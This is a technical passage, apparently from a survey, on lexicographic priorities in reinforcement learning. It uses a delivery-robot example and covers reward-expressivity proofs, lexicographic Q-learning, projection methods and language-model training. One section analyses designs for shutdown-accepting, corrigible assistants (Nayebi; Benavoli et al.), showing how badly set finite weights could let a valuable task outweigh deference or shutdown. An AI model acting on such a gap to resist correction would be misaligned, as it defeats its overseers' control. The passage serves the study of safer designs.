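$$u(o) = \begin{cases} (0,\; u'(o)) & \text{if } o \text{ is safe} \\ (-1,\; 0) & \text{if } o \text{ is unsafe,} \end{cases}$$

where $u'$ is an ordinary scalar utility. The expected first entry is the probability of safety minus 1. The second entry breaks ties, and between lotteries that are equally safe it ranks them by their expected utility given safety.

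To extend this to an agent that acts repeatedly, Shakerinava and colleagues assume that past events don't affect preferences about the future. The utility of a safe, non-final event $e$ followed by a future $\tau$ is then

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\; (1 + u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big).$$

The factor $1 + u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe, so a reward counts only in the cases where no disaster follows. Suppose the robot earns 5 now, then faces a 10% chance of disaster, and earns 3 more if it avoids disaster. Without discounting, its utility is $(-0.1, 7.2)$, where 7.2 is 90% of the total reward of 8.

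### How lexicographic problems differ from constrained ones

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this still holds without continuity, given discount factors below 1. In each state, the agent can compute the best attainable vector for each action and take the action whose vector is lexicographically highest. In constrained problems, however, the optimal policy may have to randomise, as the 60:40 mixture of road and park does, and it may depend on where episodes start.

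The robot shows this dependence too. Suppose half of its deliveries begin at a second depot, where the only route has a safety of 8. If average safety must be at least 4, the robot can now take the road from the first depot every time. If all deliveries begin at the first depot, it must go back to randomising. Under the strict order, it takes the park from the first depot in both cases.

The difference arises because constrained problems violate independence as well as continuity. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) explains that feasibility depends on expectations, so mixing in a safe option can make an infeasible strategy feasible and reverse a preference. Under the earlier limit of 4, the alley is better than the road because only the alley meets the limit. Mixing each half and half with the park gives (5, 5) for the road mixture and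 (2, 7) for the alley mixture. Both mixtures meet the limit and the road mixture is faster, so the preference reverses. The strict order prefers the alley both before and after mixing.

A thresholded order on averages fails the same test, because it treats both mixtures as having a safety of 4. A deterministic optimum is therefore guaranteed only for the strict order. If the robot may randomize, capping safety at 4 makes the 60:40 mixture optimal again.

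Shakerinava and colleagues compare lexicographic and constrained objectives with a fixed penalty, using an agent that walks to a target past an unsafe region. The agent tries to minimise the length of its path and its risk, which is the share of the path inside the region. The lexicographic solution goes around the region, while the fixed penalty produces a shorter path through it. A constraint can produce either path, depending on how much risk it allows, and produces the lexicographic one when it allows none.

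### What one reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a scalar Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, usually cannot reproduce the lexicographic order. They show that if such a reward ranks all policies in an environment exactly as some rule for combining several objectives does, then a weighted sum of the original rewards also produces that ranking.

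The proof uses the fact that each objective's expected return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, as is the return under the new reward. If two policies tie on every original objective, the rule ranks them equally, so they must also tie under the new reward. Because all these returns are linear, the new return must then be a weighted sum of the original ones, plus at most a constant.

Weighted sums can't reproduce a strict order except in degenerate cases, such as two objectives that rank all policies identically. To see why, put a weight of $k$ on safety and 1 on speed, let the robot randomise, and compare two policies worth

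$$(5,\; 4.9) \quad\text{and}\quad (4,\; 4.9 + \delta).$$

When $\delta$ is small, mixing the three routes can achieve both outcomes. The second is safer by $\delta$ but one unit slower, so a safety-first ordering prefers it for any $\delta > 0$. A weighted sum with weight $k$ on safety prefers it only if $k\delta > 1$, so every choice of $k$ misorders the pair when $\delta < 1/k$. With a weight of 100, for example, a safety improvement of 0.005 doesn't offset the loss of one unit of speed.

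Skalse and Abate derive the same negative result for thresholded orders (unless every policy meets the threshold or none can exceed it) and for judging a policy by its worst objective. Their thresholded order differs slightly in that it doesn't use the second objective to break ties below the threshold.

Allowing non-Markov rewards doesn't solve this problem. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and notes that some lexicographic orders can't be represented by any function from policies to real numbers. The standard argument applies to the robot. By randomizing between policies, it can reach every level of safety between 0 and 10, and at each level in between it has a range of speeds to choose from. A single score would have to give each of these levels its own interval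 of numbers, with no overlap between intervals. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, but there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many levels of safety.

### Finding the right policy with the wrong ranking

These results are about ranking all policies. It is much easier to find a reward whose best policy is the right one. Skalse and Abate point out that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for a Markov reward that gives 0 for the actions the policy takes and −1 for all others. Constructing this reward requires already knowing the policy. When the policy is unknown, putting a large weight on safety often helps.

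A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the highest and next-highest safety among them, and $D$ the difference between their highest and lowest speeds. For any $k > D/\Delta$, maximising $k$ times safety plus speed gives the lexicographic optimum, because a policy with less than the highest safety loses at least $k\Delta$ on safety and gains at most $D$ on speed. Allowing randomised policies doesn't change this, since some deterministic policy always maximises the weighted sum.

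For the robot, $D/\Delta$ is $10/6$, and in fact any weight above 1 is enough to select the park. Ranking the other routes correctly takes more:

| Weight on safety | Park | Alley | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 10 |

A weight of 1.2 puts the correct route first but wrongly ranks the road above the alley. A weight of 2 ranks all three routes correctly. If the robot can randomise, no weight ranks every policy correctly, as the pair of policies above shows.

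Skalse and Abate argue that a reward must reproduce the full ranking of policies, even if it already gets the optimum right, because a learner in a complicated environment rarely finds the optimum and the reward has to rank the imperfect policies it does find. Subramani and colleagues use the same test for the same reason. The argument is good against a safety weight of 1.2 but weaker against one of 10,000, which misorders only pairs of policies whose difference in safety is tiny compared with their difference in speed. A learner that estimates safety from sampled episodes probably couldn't tell which policy in such a pair is safer.

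The harder problem is knowing how large the weight must be. If the city opened a side street worth (8, 9.9), strict priority would still select the park, but the weight would now have to exceed 80. Nobody can tell what weight is sufficient without knowing the options. Skalse and Abate similarly note that approximating a lexicographic order with weights requires some prior knowledge of the highest return attainable on each objective.

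Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses the large-weight argument to design an AI assistant that accepts correction and shutdown. The assistant has five utilities, in order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with weights $\alpha_1 > \dots > \alpha_5$ and minimum gaps between them. One of the conditions is

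$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5,$$

where $B$ bounds the size of the task utility. Deference scores +1 if the assistant waits for the human and −1 if it doesn't, so failing to wait costs $2\alpha_1$. The right-hand side, doubled, is the most that the assistant could gain from truthfulness, low impact and the task together.

This works because deference is all or nothing, so there is no equivalent of a tiny $\delta$. Impact comes in degrees, so Nayebi has to assume a constant $c_{min}$ between −1 and 0 and require $\alpha_4 > (2B/|c_{min}|)\,\alpha_5$. If the weights only just satisfy this, a large enough gain on the task could outweigh an impact penalty smaller than $|c_{min}|$. All the gaps depend on $B$, so a designer who underestimates how valuable a task can be may set the weights too low.

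Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prefer to give the shutdown instruction lexical priority instead of using finite weights. If preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, the total utility is a sum, and a valuable enough task can outweigh an instruction to shut down. Lexical priority prevents this without a bound on the task's value, but it requires giving up the Archimedean property, which says that no quantity is infinitely larger than another. For all-or-nothing instructions and a task whose value really is bounded, the two designs should lead to the same behaviour.

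### When strict priority costs too much

The side street with value (8, 9.9) also shows a drawback of strict priority. The robot rejects it, giving up 8 units of speed to gain 0.1 of safety. If safety means the probability of avoiding an accident, the robot would take a three-hour detour to lower the risk of one from ten in a billion to nine in a billion. Staying in the depot would rank higher still. Since two routes hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, speed would almost never affect the choice.

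Philosophers have argued about the same problem in ethics, where some theories hold that no number of small benefits can justify, for example, killing an innocent person. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how such a theory should apply to an act that might violate its rule, and finds three possible answers. Under zero tolerance, the rule forbids any act with a probability above 0 of violating it, which includes nearly every act. Under maximal tolerance, the rule applies only when the violation is certain, which is almost never. Under a threshold, only risks below some probability $t$ can be worth taking.

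An infinite penalty can't model the priority, as *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) explains with the example of a doctor choosing between three drugs. Each would cure a fatal disease, but they have a 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 probability of killing the patient. Infinity times any positive probability is still infinity, so all three have the same expected utility and the doctor may pick any of them. Utilities with several entries fix this, because the first entry is finite and favours the third drug. They don't make the detour any more sensible, though, since even the slightest difference in the first entry still overrides all the others.

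Smith follows Chad Lee-Stronach's proposal to ignore risks that are small enough, known as de minimis risks. Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) argues that lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, even though the drive might kill someone. A robot that ignored accident risks below one in a million would take the quick route, but would still put safety first when the risk was above that threshold.

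Huemer's main objection to thresholds is that two acts can each be permissible when doing both is not. If the robot may accept up to a 1% risk of an accident and each of two deliveries carries a 0.9% risk, it may make either one but not both, because together they carry a risk of about 1.8%. In reinforcement learning, a designer can partly address this by applying the threshold to the return of a whole policy instead of to each act. The result then depends on whether the designer defines an episode as one delivery or a week of them.

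Smith worries that de minimis risks could destabilise decision theory. For example, one can describe a 1% risk of a crash as a thousand different crashes, each too unlikely to count. Smith proposes defining negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. Barrington (2022) raises another difficulty in *Deontological decision theory*. If some benefit outweighs a small risk, a larger benefit should presumably outweigh a larger risk, and then it is hard to see why the trade-off should stop at a threshold. Barrington's alternative filters out certain acts before maximising, which is similar to a constraint.

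Zero tolerance is easier to defend when the agent can be sure whether it is complying. Huemer discusses a rule against intending harm, as opposed to causing it, and doubts that people can be certain even of their own intentions. An agent can more easily be sure of complying with a rule about its own move. Nayebi's assistant either waits for the human or doesn't, so it doesn't face a small probability of violating the rule, and putting deference strictly first needn't paralyse it. A robot can't be sure of avoiding accidents in the same way, because the outcome also depends on traffic and weather.

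Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where objectives can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. Where objectives can be traded off, a threshold or some slack seems unavoidable, so the owner still has to choose a number, even if they wanted to avoid doing so. That number is in units of safety, which makes it easier to think about than a weight, but it can matter just as much. If the robot must commit to one route, counting safety up to 4 selects the alley, while counting it up to 4.1 selects the park and reduces speed from 4 to 0.

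## Learning a policy under a strict order of priorities

A strict order is easy to apply to a table of exact values, but a learning agent has only estimates. Speed should decide between routes that tie on safety, but two noisy estimates almost never tie. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two families of algorithms that handle this with a small tolerance. One family estimates the value of each action, and the other adjusts the policy directly.

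### Filtering the actions

The value-based algorithms keep a separate estimate for each objective. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the estimated return on objective $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. To choose an action, the agent starts with the full set $A_0$ and lets each objective in turn remove the actions that fall too far short:

$$A_i = \left\{a \in A_{i-1} : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}} Q_i(s,a') - \tau\right\}$$

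Here $\tau$ is the tolerance. The agent chooses at random among the actions that remain after the last objective is applied, and occasionally takes a random action to keep exploring.

Lexicographic Q-learning applies the same filter when it updates the estimates. After the agent takes action $a$, receives the reward $r_i$ and arrives in state $s'$, the update is

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}} Q_i(s',a')\right),$$

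where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $A_{i-1}$ is the filtered set in $s'$. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over every action. With safety first, an estimate of speed counts only the speed that the agent can still reach while choosing the safest actions.

Suppose the park has two paths, both with a safety of 10. The gravel path has a speed of 0 and the paved path a speed of 3, so the paved path is the lexicographic optimum. After some deliveries, the robot might estimate their safety at 10.02 and 9.97, respectively. With no tolerance, it takes the gravel path without comparing speeds. With a tolerance of 0.1, both paths pass the safety filter, and the robot takes the faster paved one.

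Too large a tolerance acts like slack and lets the robot choose routes that are less safe. For example, if the city has the side street worth (8, 9.9), the tolerance must be below 0.1, or the robot will take the side street. The right tolerance depends on the gaps between the true values, which the robot is still learning.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if $\tau$ is positive but smaller than the smallest gap between two actions' true values on any objective. They presumably mean the smallest nonzero gap, because otherwise an exact tie would rule out any tolerance, and ties are the reason for having one. The proof also needs finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, suitably shrinking learning rates, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. They acknowledge that the condition on $\tau$ is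 strong, because in general nobody can work out the upper limit beforehand.

If the tolerance shrinks towards zero during training faster than the estimates converge, the filter can wrongly discard one of two tied actions and never readmit it. Skalse and colleagues expect slow shrinkage to work in practice, but they don't have a proof.

For any fixed tolerance $\tau$, the agent is guaranteed to lose at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ on the first objective in the limit, because it may give up as much as $\tau$ at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, the total loss could reach 10. The same bound applies to the second objective, relative to the lexicographic optimum's value on it. The third objective has no such bound, because an action that is slightly too unsafe can pass the first filter and then be chosen for its speed, whatever its value on the third objective.

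### Holding one objective while improving the next

The policy-based algorithms treat each priority as a limit on the ones below it. Suppose training has raised the higher objectives to $k_1, \dots, k_{i-1}$. The algorithm then improves objective $i$ without giving up those gains:

$$\max_\theta \; K_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_j(\theta) \ge k_j - \tau \text{ for all } j < i$$

$K_i$ is the function of the policy's parameters that the underlying algorithm would maximise if objective $i$ were the only one. Lagrange multipliers enforce the limits, as in constrained reinforcement learning, except that the algorithm has to find the limits itself. The tolerance is needed here for a different reason, which is to satisfy Slater's condition. Without it, the condition would fail because no policy can exceed the highest attainable safety.

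Finishing training on safety before starting on speed can be slow. Skalse and colleagues instead update everything at once, with step sizes that shrink at different rates. The value estimates move fastest, followed by the policy's steps for the first objective, the multiplier that protects it, the steps for the second objective, and so on. By the time a slow quantity has changed much, the faster ones have settled.

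With two objectives, each update follows a single combined gradient,

$$(\beta_1 + \lambda\beta_2)\,\nabla K_1 + \beta_2\,\nabla K_2,$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the two step sizes and $\lambda$ is the multiplier. Since $\beta_2$ shrinks faster than $\beta_1$, the weight on safety relative to speed grows without limit. This is the large-weight argument again, but the designer no longer has to guess how large a weight is enough.

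The convergence theorem makes two smoothness assumptions:

- The policy is twice continuously differentiable in its parameters.
- The value estimates, if the algorithm uses them, are continuously differentiable in theirs.

The theorem requires only that the rewards be bounded, but it also assumes that the value estimates converge when the policy is held fixed and that the single-objective version of the algorithm converges. The lexicographic version then reaches the same kind of optimum, local or global, as the single-objective version, up to an error that depends on how well the networks can represent policies and values.

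Skalse and colleagues apply this to two standard algorithms. Lexicographic A2C (LA2C) converges to a local optimum if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent can reach any state from any other under every policy, and the value estimates are linear in a set of independent features. Lexicographic PPO (LPPO) comes close to a global optimum with two-layer neural networks, and the error vanishes as the networks get wider. These networks use ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, so they don't strictly satisfy the theorem's first assumption. A further condition keeps the data from concentrating near the kinks.

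One step of the proof looks weak because it assumes that if gradient ascent can find the best policy for each objective separately, it can do the same for a weighted sum of them. The robot whose camera can't distinguish the junctions is a counterexample. Its value vector is $(10p^2,\, 10(1-p)^2)$, where $p$ is the probability of turning left. From $p = 0.3$, gradient ascent reaches the best value for speed alone, at $p = 1$, and for safety alone, at $p = 0$. With weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety, it goes to $p = 0$ and scores 4, although $p = 1$ would score 6. The conclusion probably still holds for policies flexible enough to converge on any reward, because a weighted sum of rewards with the same discount factor is itself a reward.

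### Three tests with a safety cost

Skalse and colleagues tested LA2C, LPPO and LDQN, which is lexicographic Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Each had to minimise a cost first and maximise reward second. They compared these with constrained algorithms that had preset limits and so were solving a somewhat different problem. One of them, RCPO, had to keep the expected cost at or below 10, 5 and 1 in the three environments. Every algorithm ran ten times in each environment.

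In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. All three lexicographic algorithms learned quite safe policies. LDQN earned the most reward of the safer methods, about as much as ordinary algorithms that ignore the cost. LA2C and LPPO reduced the cost further but earned less reward.

In GridNav, the agent crosses a large grid to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, and at each step it has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. LDQN was the safest method but earned no reward. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward and were about as safe as RCPO.

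LDQN's result may be optimal under the strict order. If random moves make every journey to the goal slightly risky, the safest policy is to avoid the unsafe squares and never head for the goal. The tolerance may have made little difference. It was 5% of the best estimated value, and if costs count as negative rewards, that value is close to zero for an agent that avoids nearly all cost.

In the third environment, Intersection, a car crosses dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 for each collision. No algorithm had noticeably fewer collisions than an agent acting at random, but all of them learned to arrive more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the algorithm optimises the second objective when the first is too hard. An owner who put safety first might disagree, and would probably not want a car on the road that had learned to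 reach its destination but not to avoid collisions.

These algorithms aim for a safe final policy but don't guarantee safety during training. Unlike constrained methods, they don't require anyone to know in advance what level of safety is attainable. On random problems with 256 or 512 states, their training time grew less than proportionally with the number of rewards.

### Why thresholds defeat Q-learning

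Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced thresholded lexicographic Q-learning in 1998 to handle thresholded orders. It caps each estimate at its threshold $c_i$:

$$\hat{Q}_i(s,a) = \min\left(c_i,\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_i + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}} \hat{Q}_i(s',a')\right]\right)$$

All actions that reach the cap tie, and the next objective chooses among them.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this goes wrong. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, in which the best value of a state depends only on the next reward and the best value of the next state. This is correct for a single reward, because past rewards don't change what the agent should do next. With a threshold on the total, past rewards determine how much the agent still needs, so they can affect what it should do next.

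Their example is a driver who wants the most enjoyable trip that fits a budget for tolls. Suppose the budget is \$10 (the amounts are invented), and the driver reaches a city where the scenic road costs \$5 and the dull road is free. A driver who has spent \$2 so far should take the scenic road, and one who has spent \$8 should not. But the estimate for that city covers only future tolls, so both drivers compare \$5 with the full budget and take the scenic road, and the second spends \$13 in total.

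Tercan and Prabhu credit Vamplew and colleagues with identifying this failure in 2011, when they showed that the method can't account for rewards already received. Tercan and Prabhu add another case, in which the agent receives no reward on the first objective until it reaches a goal. Their example is a small maze where the direct route to the goal takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while a detour takes four steps and avoids it. The first objective is to reach the goal, for a reward of 1, and the second is to avoid bad tiles.

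With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9 at the start and the detour 0.729. If the threshold is 1, only the final step into the goal reaches it. Everywhere else the agent chooses by the first objective alone, so it walks over the bad tile. Lowering the threshold to 0.729 makes the detour acceptable at the start. But next to the goal, bumping into a wall is worth 0.9, because the agent could still enter the goal one step later. That also passes the threshold, so the rule never forces the agent to reach the goal. Without discounting the problem is worse, since every action is worth 1.

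Slack doesn't fix this. To allow the detour, the slack must be at least $0.9 - 0.729 = 0.171$. But it must also be less than $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, because the slack applies at every step, and a larger one would let the agent keep bumping into the wall forever instead of entering the goal. Both requirements can be met only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, far lower than the values people normally use.

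Tercan and Prabhu suggest that this problem did not appear in earlier experiments because the second objective in Deep Sea Treasure is to finish quickly, which pushes the agent towards ending the episode anyway. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by using a tiny tolerance. But in this maze, a tiny tolerance again makes the agent cross the bad tile, because strict priority doesn't permit a detour that delays reaching the goal.

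Adding the remaining budget to the state makes the recursion work again. The driver who has spent \$2 and the one who has spent \$8 are then in different states, just as the taxi with two neighbourhoods needed to remember its earlier rides. Tercan and Prabhu give the driver a single reward, which is the enjoyment of the trip if the driver stays within the budget and a penalty proportional to the overspending otherwise. They prove that this ranks individual trips correctly. If tolls are random, however, maximising the expected reward would accept some risk of overspending in exchange for a more enjoyable trip, so the budget would no longer have strict priority. With several thresholds, the agent also has to find out how many it can meet together, for instance by adding them one at a time until it can no longer meet them all.

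### Projecting the update

Policy gradients avoid the faulty recursion because they improve the return of whole episodes and don't need an optimal value for each state. Tercan and Prabhu's Lexicographic Projection Algorithm computes a gradient for each objective and finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold. It then changes the direction of that objective's gradient so that a step doesn't harm the more important objectives.

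The simplest way to bend it is to remove whatever part works against a higher objective. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient to follow and $\mathbf{a}$ is the gradient to protect, and they point in conflicting directions, the projection is

$$\mathbf{g} - \frac{\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{a}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2}\,\mathbf{a}.$$

Suppose the robot may randomise, starts with equal probabilities for road, alley and park, and has a safety threshold of 4. Its average safety is 4.67, which meets the threshold, so the algorithm tries to increase speed. The speed gradient is (1.78, −0.22, −1.56), and the safety gradient is (−1.56, −0.22, 1.78). Removing the part of the speed gradient that lies along the safety gradient leaves about (0.26, −0.44, 0.18). A step in this direction moves probability from the alley to the other two routes, which raises speed and keeps safety the same to first order.

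The projected step preserves safety only to first order. It is at a right angle to the safety gradient, so if safety is a strictly concave function of the parameters, any nonzero step in that direction lowers safety. Tercan and Prabhu therefore project onto a cone around the protected gradient, so that the step makes an angle of at most $90° - \Delta$ with that gradient. Setting the margin $\Delta$ to zero gives the formula above, which is close to a method that Uchibe and Doya published in 2008.

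This caution can stop the algorithm early or limit the speed it reaches. The robot's two gradients are 167° apart, so with a margin of more than about 6.6° the algorithm would find no acceptable direction and stop immediately. Even with no margin, it protects the current safety of 4.67 rather than the threshold of 4, so it would approach a mixture of road and park with a speed of 5.33, although 6 is possible. An optional rule helps by ignoring any higher-priority objective that is comfortably above its threshold. On a test problem with two simple functions, the rule raised the final value of the second objective from −0.580 to −0.554, but the search zigzagged as it repeatedly overshot the threshold and came back.

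Tercan and Prabhu prove that, with small enough steps, the algorithm improves the current objective without lowering the ones it has already satisfied, until no sufficiently cautious step exists. The proof assumes that every objective is smooth and concave in the parameters. Expected return generally isn't concave, so the proof doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

The experiments combine the projection with REINFORCE. In a maze where the first objective was to avoid bad tiles along the way, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. In a maze where the first objective was to reach the goal, 4 of 10 did. Thresholded Q-learning fails completely on both kinds of problem, so the new method is an improvement, but it isn't yet dependable.

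The last test was Fruit Tree Navigation, in which an agent descends a binary tree of depth 5 to find a fruit with the right mix of six nutrients. Thresholded Q-learning and projection with no margin both failed. Projection onto a cone succeeded with the right margin, but the result was sensitive to the choice of margin. Tercan and Prabhu expect less noisy policy-gradient algorithms to reduce this sensitivity.

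### Strict priorities for language models

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, want a language model to be harmless or honest first and helpful second. They note that optimising one goal and then the other is well defined under assumptions such as convexity, which neural networks don't satisfy, and so they approximate it with pairwise preferences. (Convexity matters for finding the optimum. The order itself makes sense without it.)

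The model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them from 1 to 10 on harmlessness and helpfulness, and then writes an improved answer. The method keeps the prompt only if the improved answer beats all the others on both scores. It then forms pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher on harmlessness, or ties on harmlessness and scores higher on helpfulness, and trains the model to favour the preferred answers.

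A proof in the appendix applies the large-weight argument to the utility $\lambda \times \text{harmlessness} + \text{helpfulness}$. With whole-number scores from 1 to 10, any $\lambda$ above 9 reproduces the order. But Huang and colleagues train with a loss that doesn't include $\lambda$. It weights each pair by the difference between the two answers' total scores, which count both qualities equally. If one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness, and another scores 3 and 9, the method correctly ranks the first higher. But their totals are equal, so the pair has a weight of zero and doesn't contribute to training.

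Pairs that include the improved answer don't test the priority either, since that answer scores higher on both qualities. The model therefore learns from the training data mostly to improve both qualities together, and the strict order probably has little influence.

The results fit this reading. On prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 9.62 to 9.90 on harmlessness and from 5.23 to 7.14 on helpfulness. A variant with a different loss scored 9.96 and 5.80. The variant would rank higher under a strict order that puts harmlessness first, although most people would surely choose the main version. When Huang and colleagues tested the SafeRLHF-trained model on another dataset, WildGuard, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 but helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

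*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write research proposals, using a reward it calls lexicographic. A second model judges each proposal on nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary: grounding, feasibility, problem, risk and method. The other four are layout, writing, innovation and length. If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the number it meets out of all nine.

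| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |

This reward doesn't follow a lexicographic order. A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all the secondary ones scores higher than a perfect proposal, and meeting a fourth primary criterion would lower its reward from 7 to 4. Giving five points for each primary criterion and one for each secondary would produce the intended order, since the secondary criteria would add up to at most 4.

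The model improved anyway. After one round of feedback, its proposals met about 3.2 primary criteria on average, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model, and it beat the much larger Gemini 3 Flash on four of the five primary criteria. If most proposals also met fewer than four primary criteria during training, the reward was usually a plain count of all nine criteria, which may explain why the formula did little damage.

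*EvoIdeator* attributes the model's weak scores on innovation and length to the priority on scientific rigour, but a plain count gives rigour no priority. Innovation also rose from 0.41 to 0.47 relative to the untrained model, and only length fell, from 0.33 to 0.18.

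## Which derivatives the methods need

The reward in *EvoIdeator* is a count of yes-or-no verdicts. It moves in whole steps and has no useful slope, yet training on it still improved the model. Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, name reinforcement learning among the applications in which gradient information is usually unavailable. That is often true of the reward, but the expected return usually does have a gradient. The confusion arises because "gradient" can refer to any of four derivatives:

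| Derivative of | With respect to | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's action probabilities | The policy's parameters | How a parameter changes the chance of taking the road |
| The reward | The state and action | How steering slightly to the left changes the speed score |
| The environment's next state | The current state and action | How steering slightly to the left changes the robot's next position |
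| The function that combines the objectives | The expected returns | How much the owner's utility rises with average safety |

### A reward that only passes or fails

With a single objective, the policy gradient needs only the derivative of the action probabilities. Suppose the robot must choose between two doors, and earns 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. It has one parameter $\theta$ and picks the right door with probability

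$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}.$$

When the agent picks the right door, the derivative of the log probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$, and the reward multiplies it by 1. When the agent picks the wrong door, the reward multiplies the derivative by 0. The agent picks the right door with probability $p$, so the average is $p(1-p)$, which is the derivative of $p$ and equals 0.25 at $\theta = 0$. The probability of earning the reward changes smoothly with $\theta$, even though the reward itself is either 0 or 1.

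Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, call this the score-function estimator. It works even if the reward is discontinuous, and it needs no derivative of the environment because the transition probabilities drop out of the formula.

The estimator uses only the rewards it samples, which is a serious limitation when success is rare. If the probability of success $p$ is 0.001, the gradient is about 0.001, and 999 attempts in 1,000 contribute nothing to the estimate.

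### Language models with checked answers

Developers train language models to reason this way. The model answers a problem, and a program checks the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards and lists suitable checks, including unit tests for code, proof checkers for formal logic and the final result of a game. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 ran programs against test cases from LeetCode, a site of coding exercises, and checked the answers to mathematical problems.

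The score-function estimator needs derivatives only of the probability of each token (a word or part of a word), which the network computes with differentiable operations. It doesn't need the derivative of the reward, so the reward can be the result of a unit test, which isn't differentiable with respect to the program it tests. Even a smooth reward couldn't be differentiated directly through the sampled tokens, because the model draws them from a discrete set.

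GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average answers more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all have the same reward and the group contributes nothing. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) conclude more generally that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no refinement of the policy gradient will help.

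*The Hitchhiker's Guide* argues that a checker avoids the errors of a learned reward model and can fail only by passing an incorrect answer. This exception can be large, since a weak set of tests is also a flawed reward. A checker also misses faults it doesn't test for. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained only on rule-based rewards, mixed languages in its answers, and the developers added later training stages to fix this.

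### Methods that differentiate the reward or the environment

If the reward does have a slope, using it can make learning much less noisy. Suppose the robot steers at an angle $a = \theta + z$, where $z$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise doesn't depend on $\theta$, so one can hold it fixed and differentiate the reward directly:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[r(\theta + z)] = \mathbb{E}_z[r'(\theta + z)]$$

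This is the pathwise estimator. If the reward is $r(a) = a$, every sample gives a slope of 1, which is the right answer with no noise. The score-function estimate, $a(a - \theta)$, also averages 1, but its standard deviation is about 10 at $\theta = 10$. Subtracting a baseline of 10 from the reward reduces that to about 1.4.

The pathwise estimator doesn't work with a pass-or-fail reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 if $a > 0$ and 0 otherwise. At $\theta = 0$, its chance of passing rises by about 0.40 per unit of $\theta$, and the score-function estimator finds this slope. The pathwise estimator gives 0 on every sample because it differentiates a step function. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) explains that the pathwise estimator works with a function that is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, so the function can have kinks but not jumps.

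Some algorithms avoid needing the true reward's derivative by differentiating a learned substitute. The methods for deterministic policies that Murphy describes differentiate an estimate of value, while others, such as Dreamer, train a network to predict the environment and differentiate the network. Although the substitute is smooth, its derivative can be wrong.

In robotics, one can also differentiate a physics simulator. The effect of the current state on the return has two parts, an immediate effect on the reward and an effect on the next state, which matters for all later rewards. Writing $\mathbf{g}_t$ for the derivative of the return from step $t$ onwards with respect to the state, this gives

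$$\mathbf{g}_t = D r_t + \gamma\,(D s_{t+1})^{\top}\, \mathbf{g}_{t+1},$$

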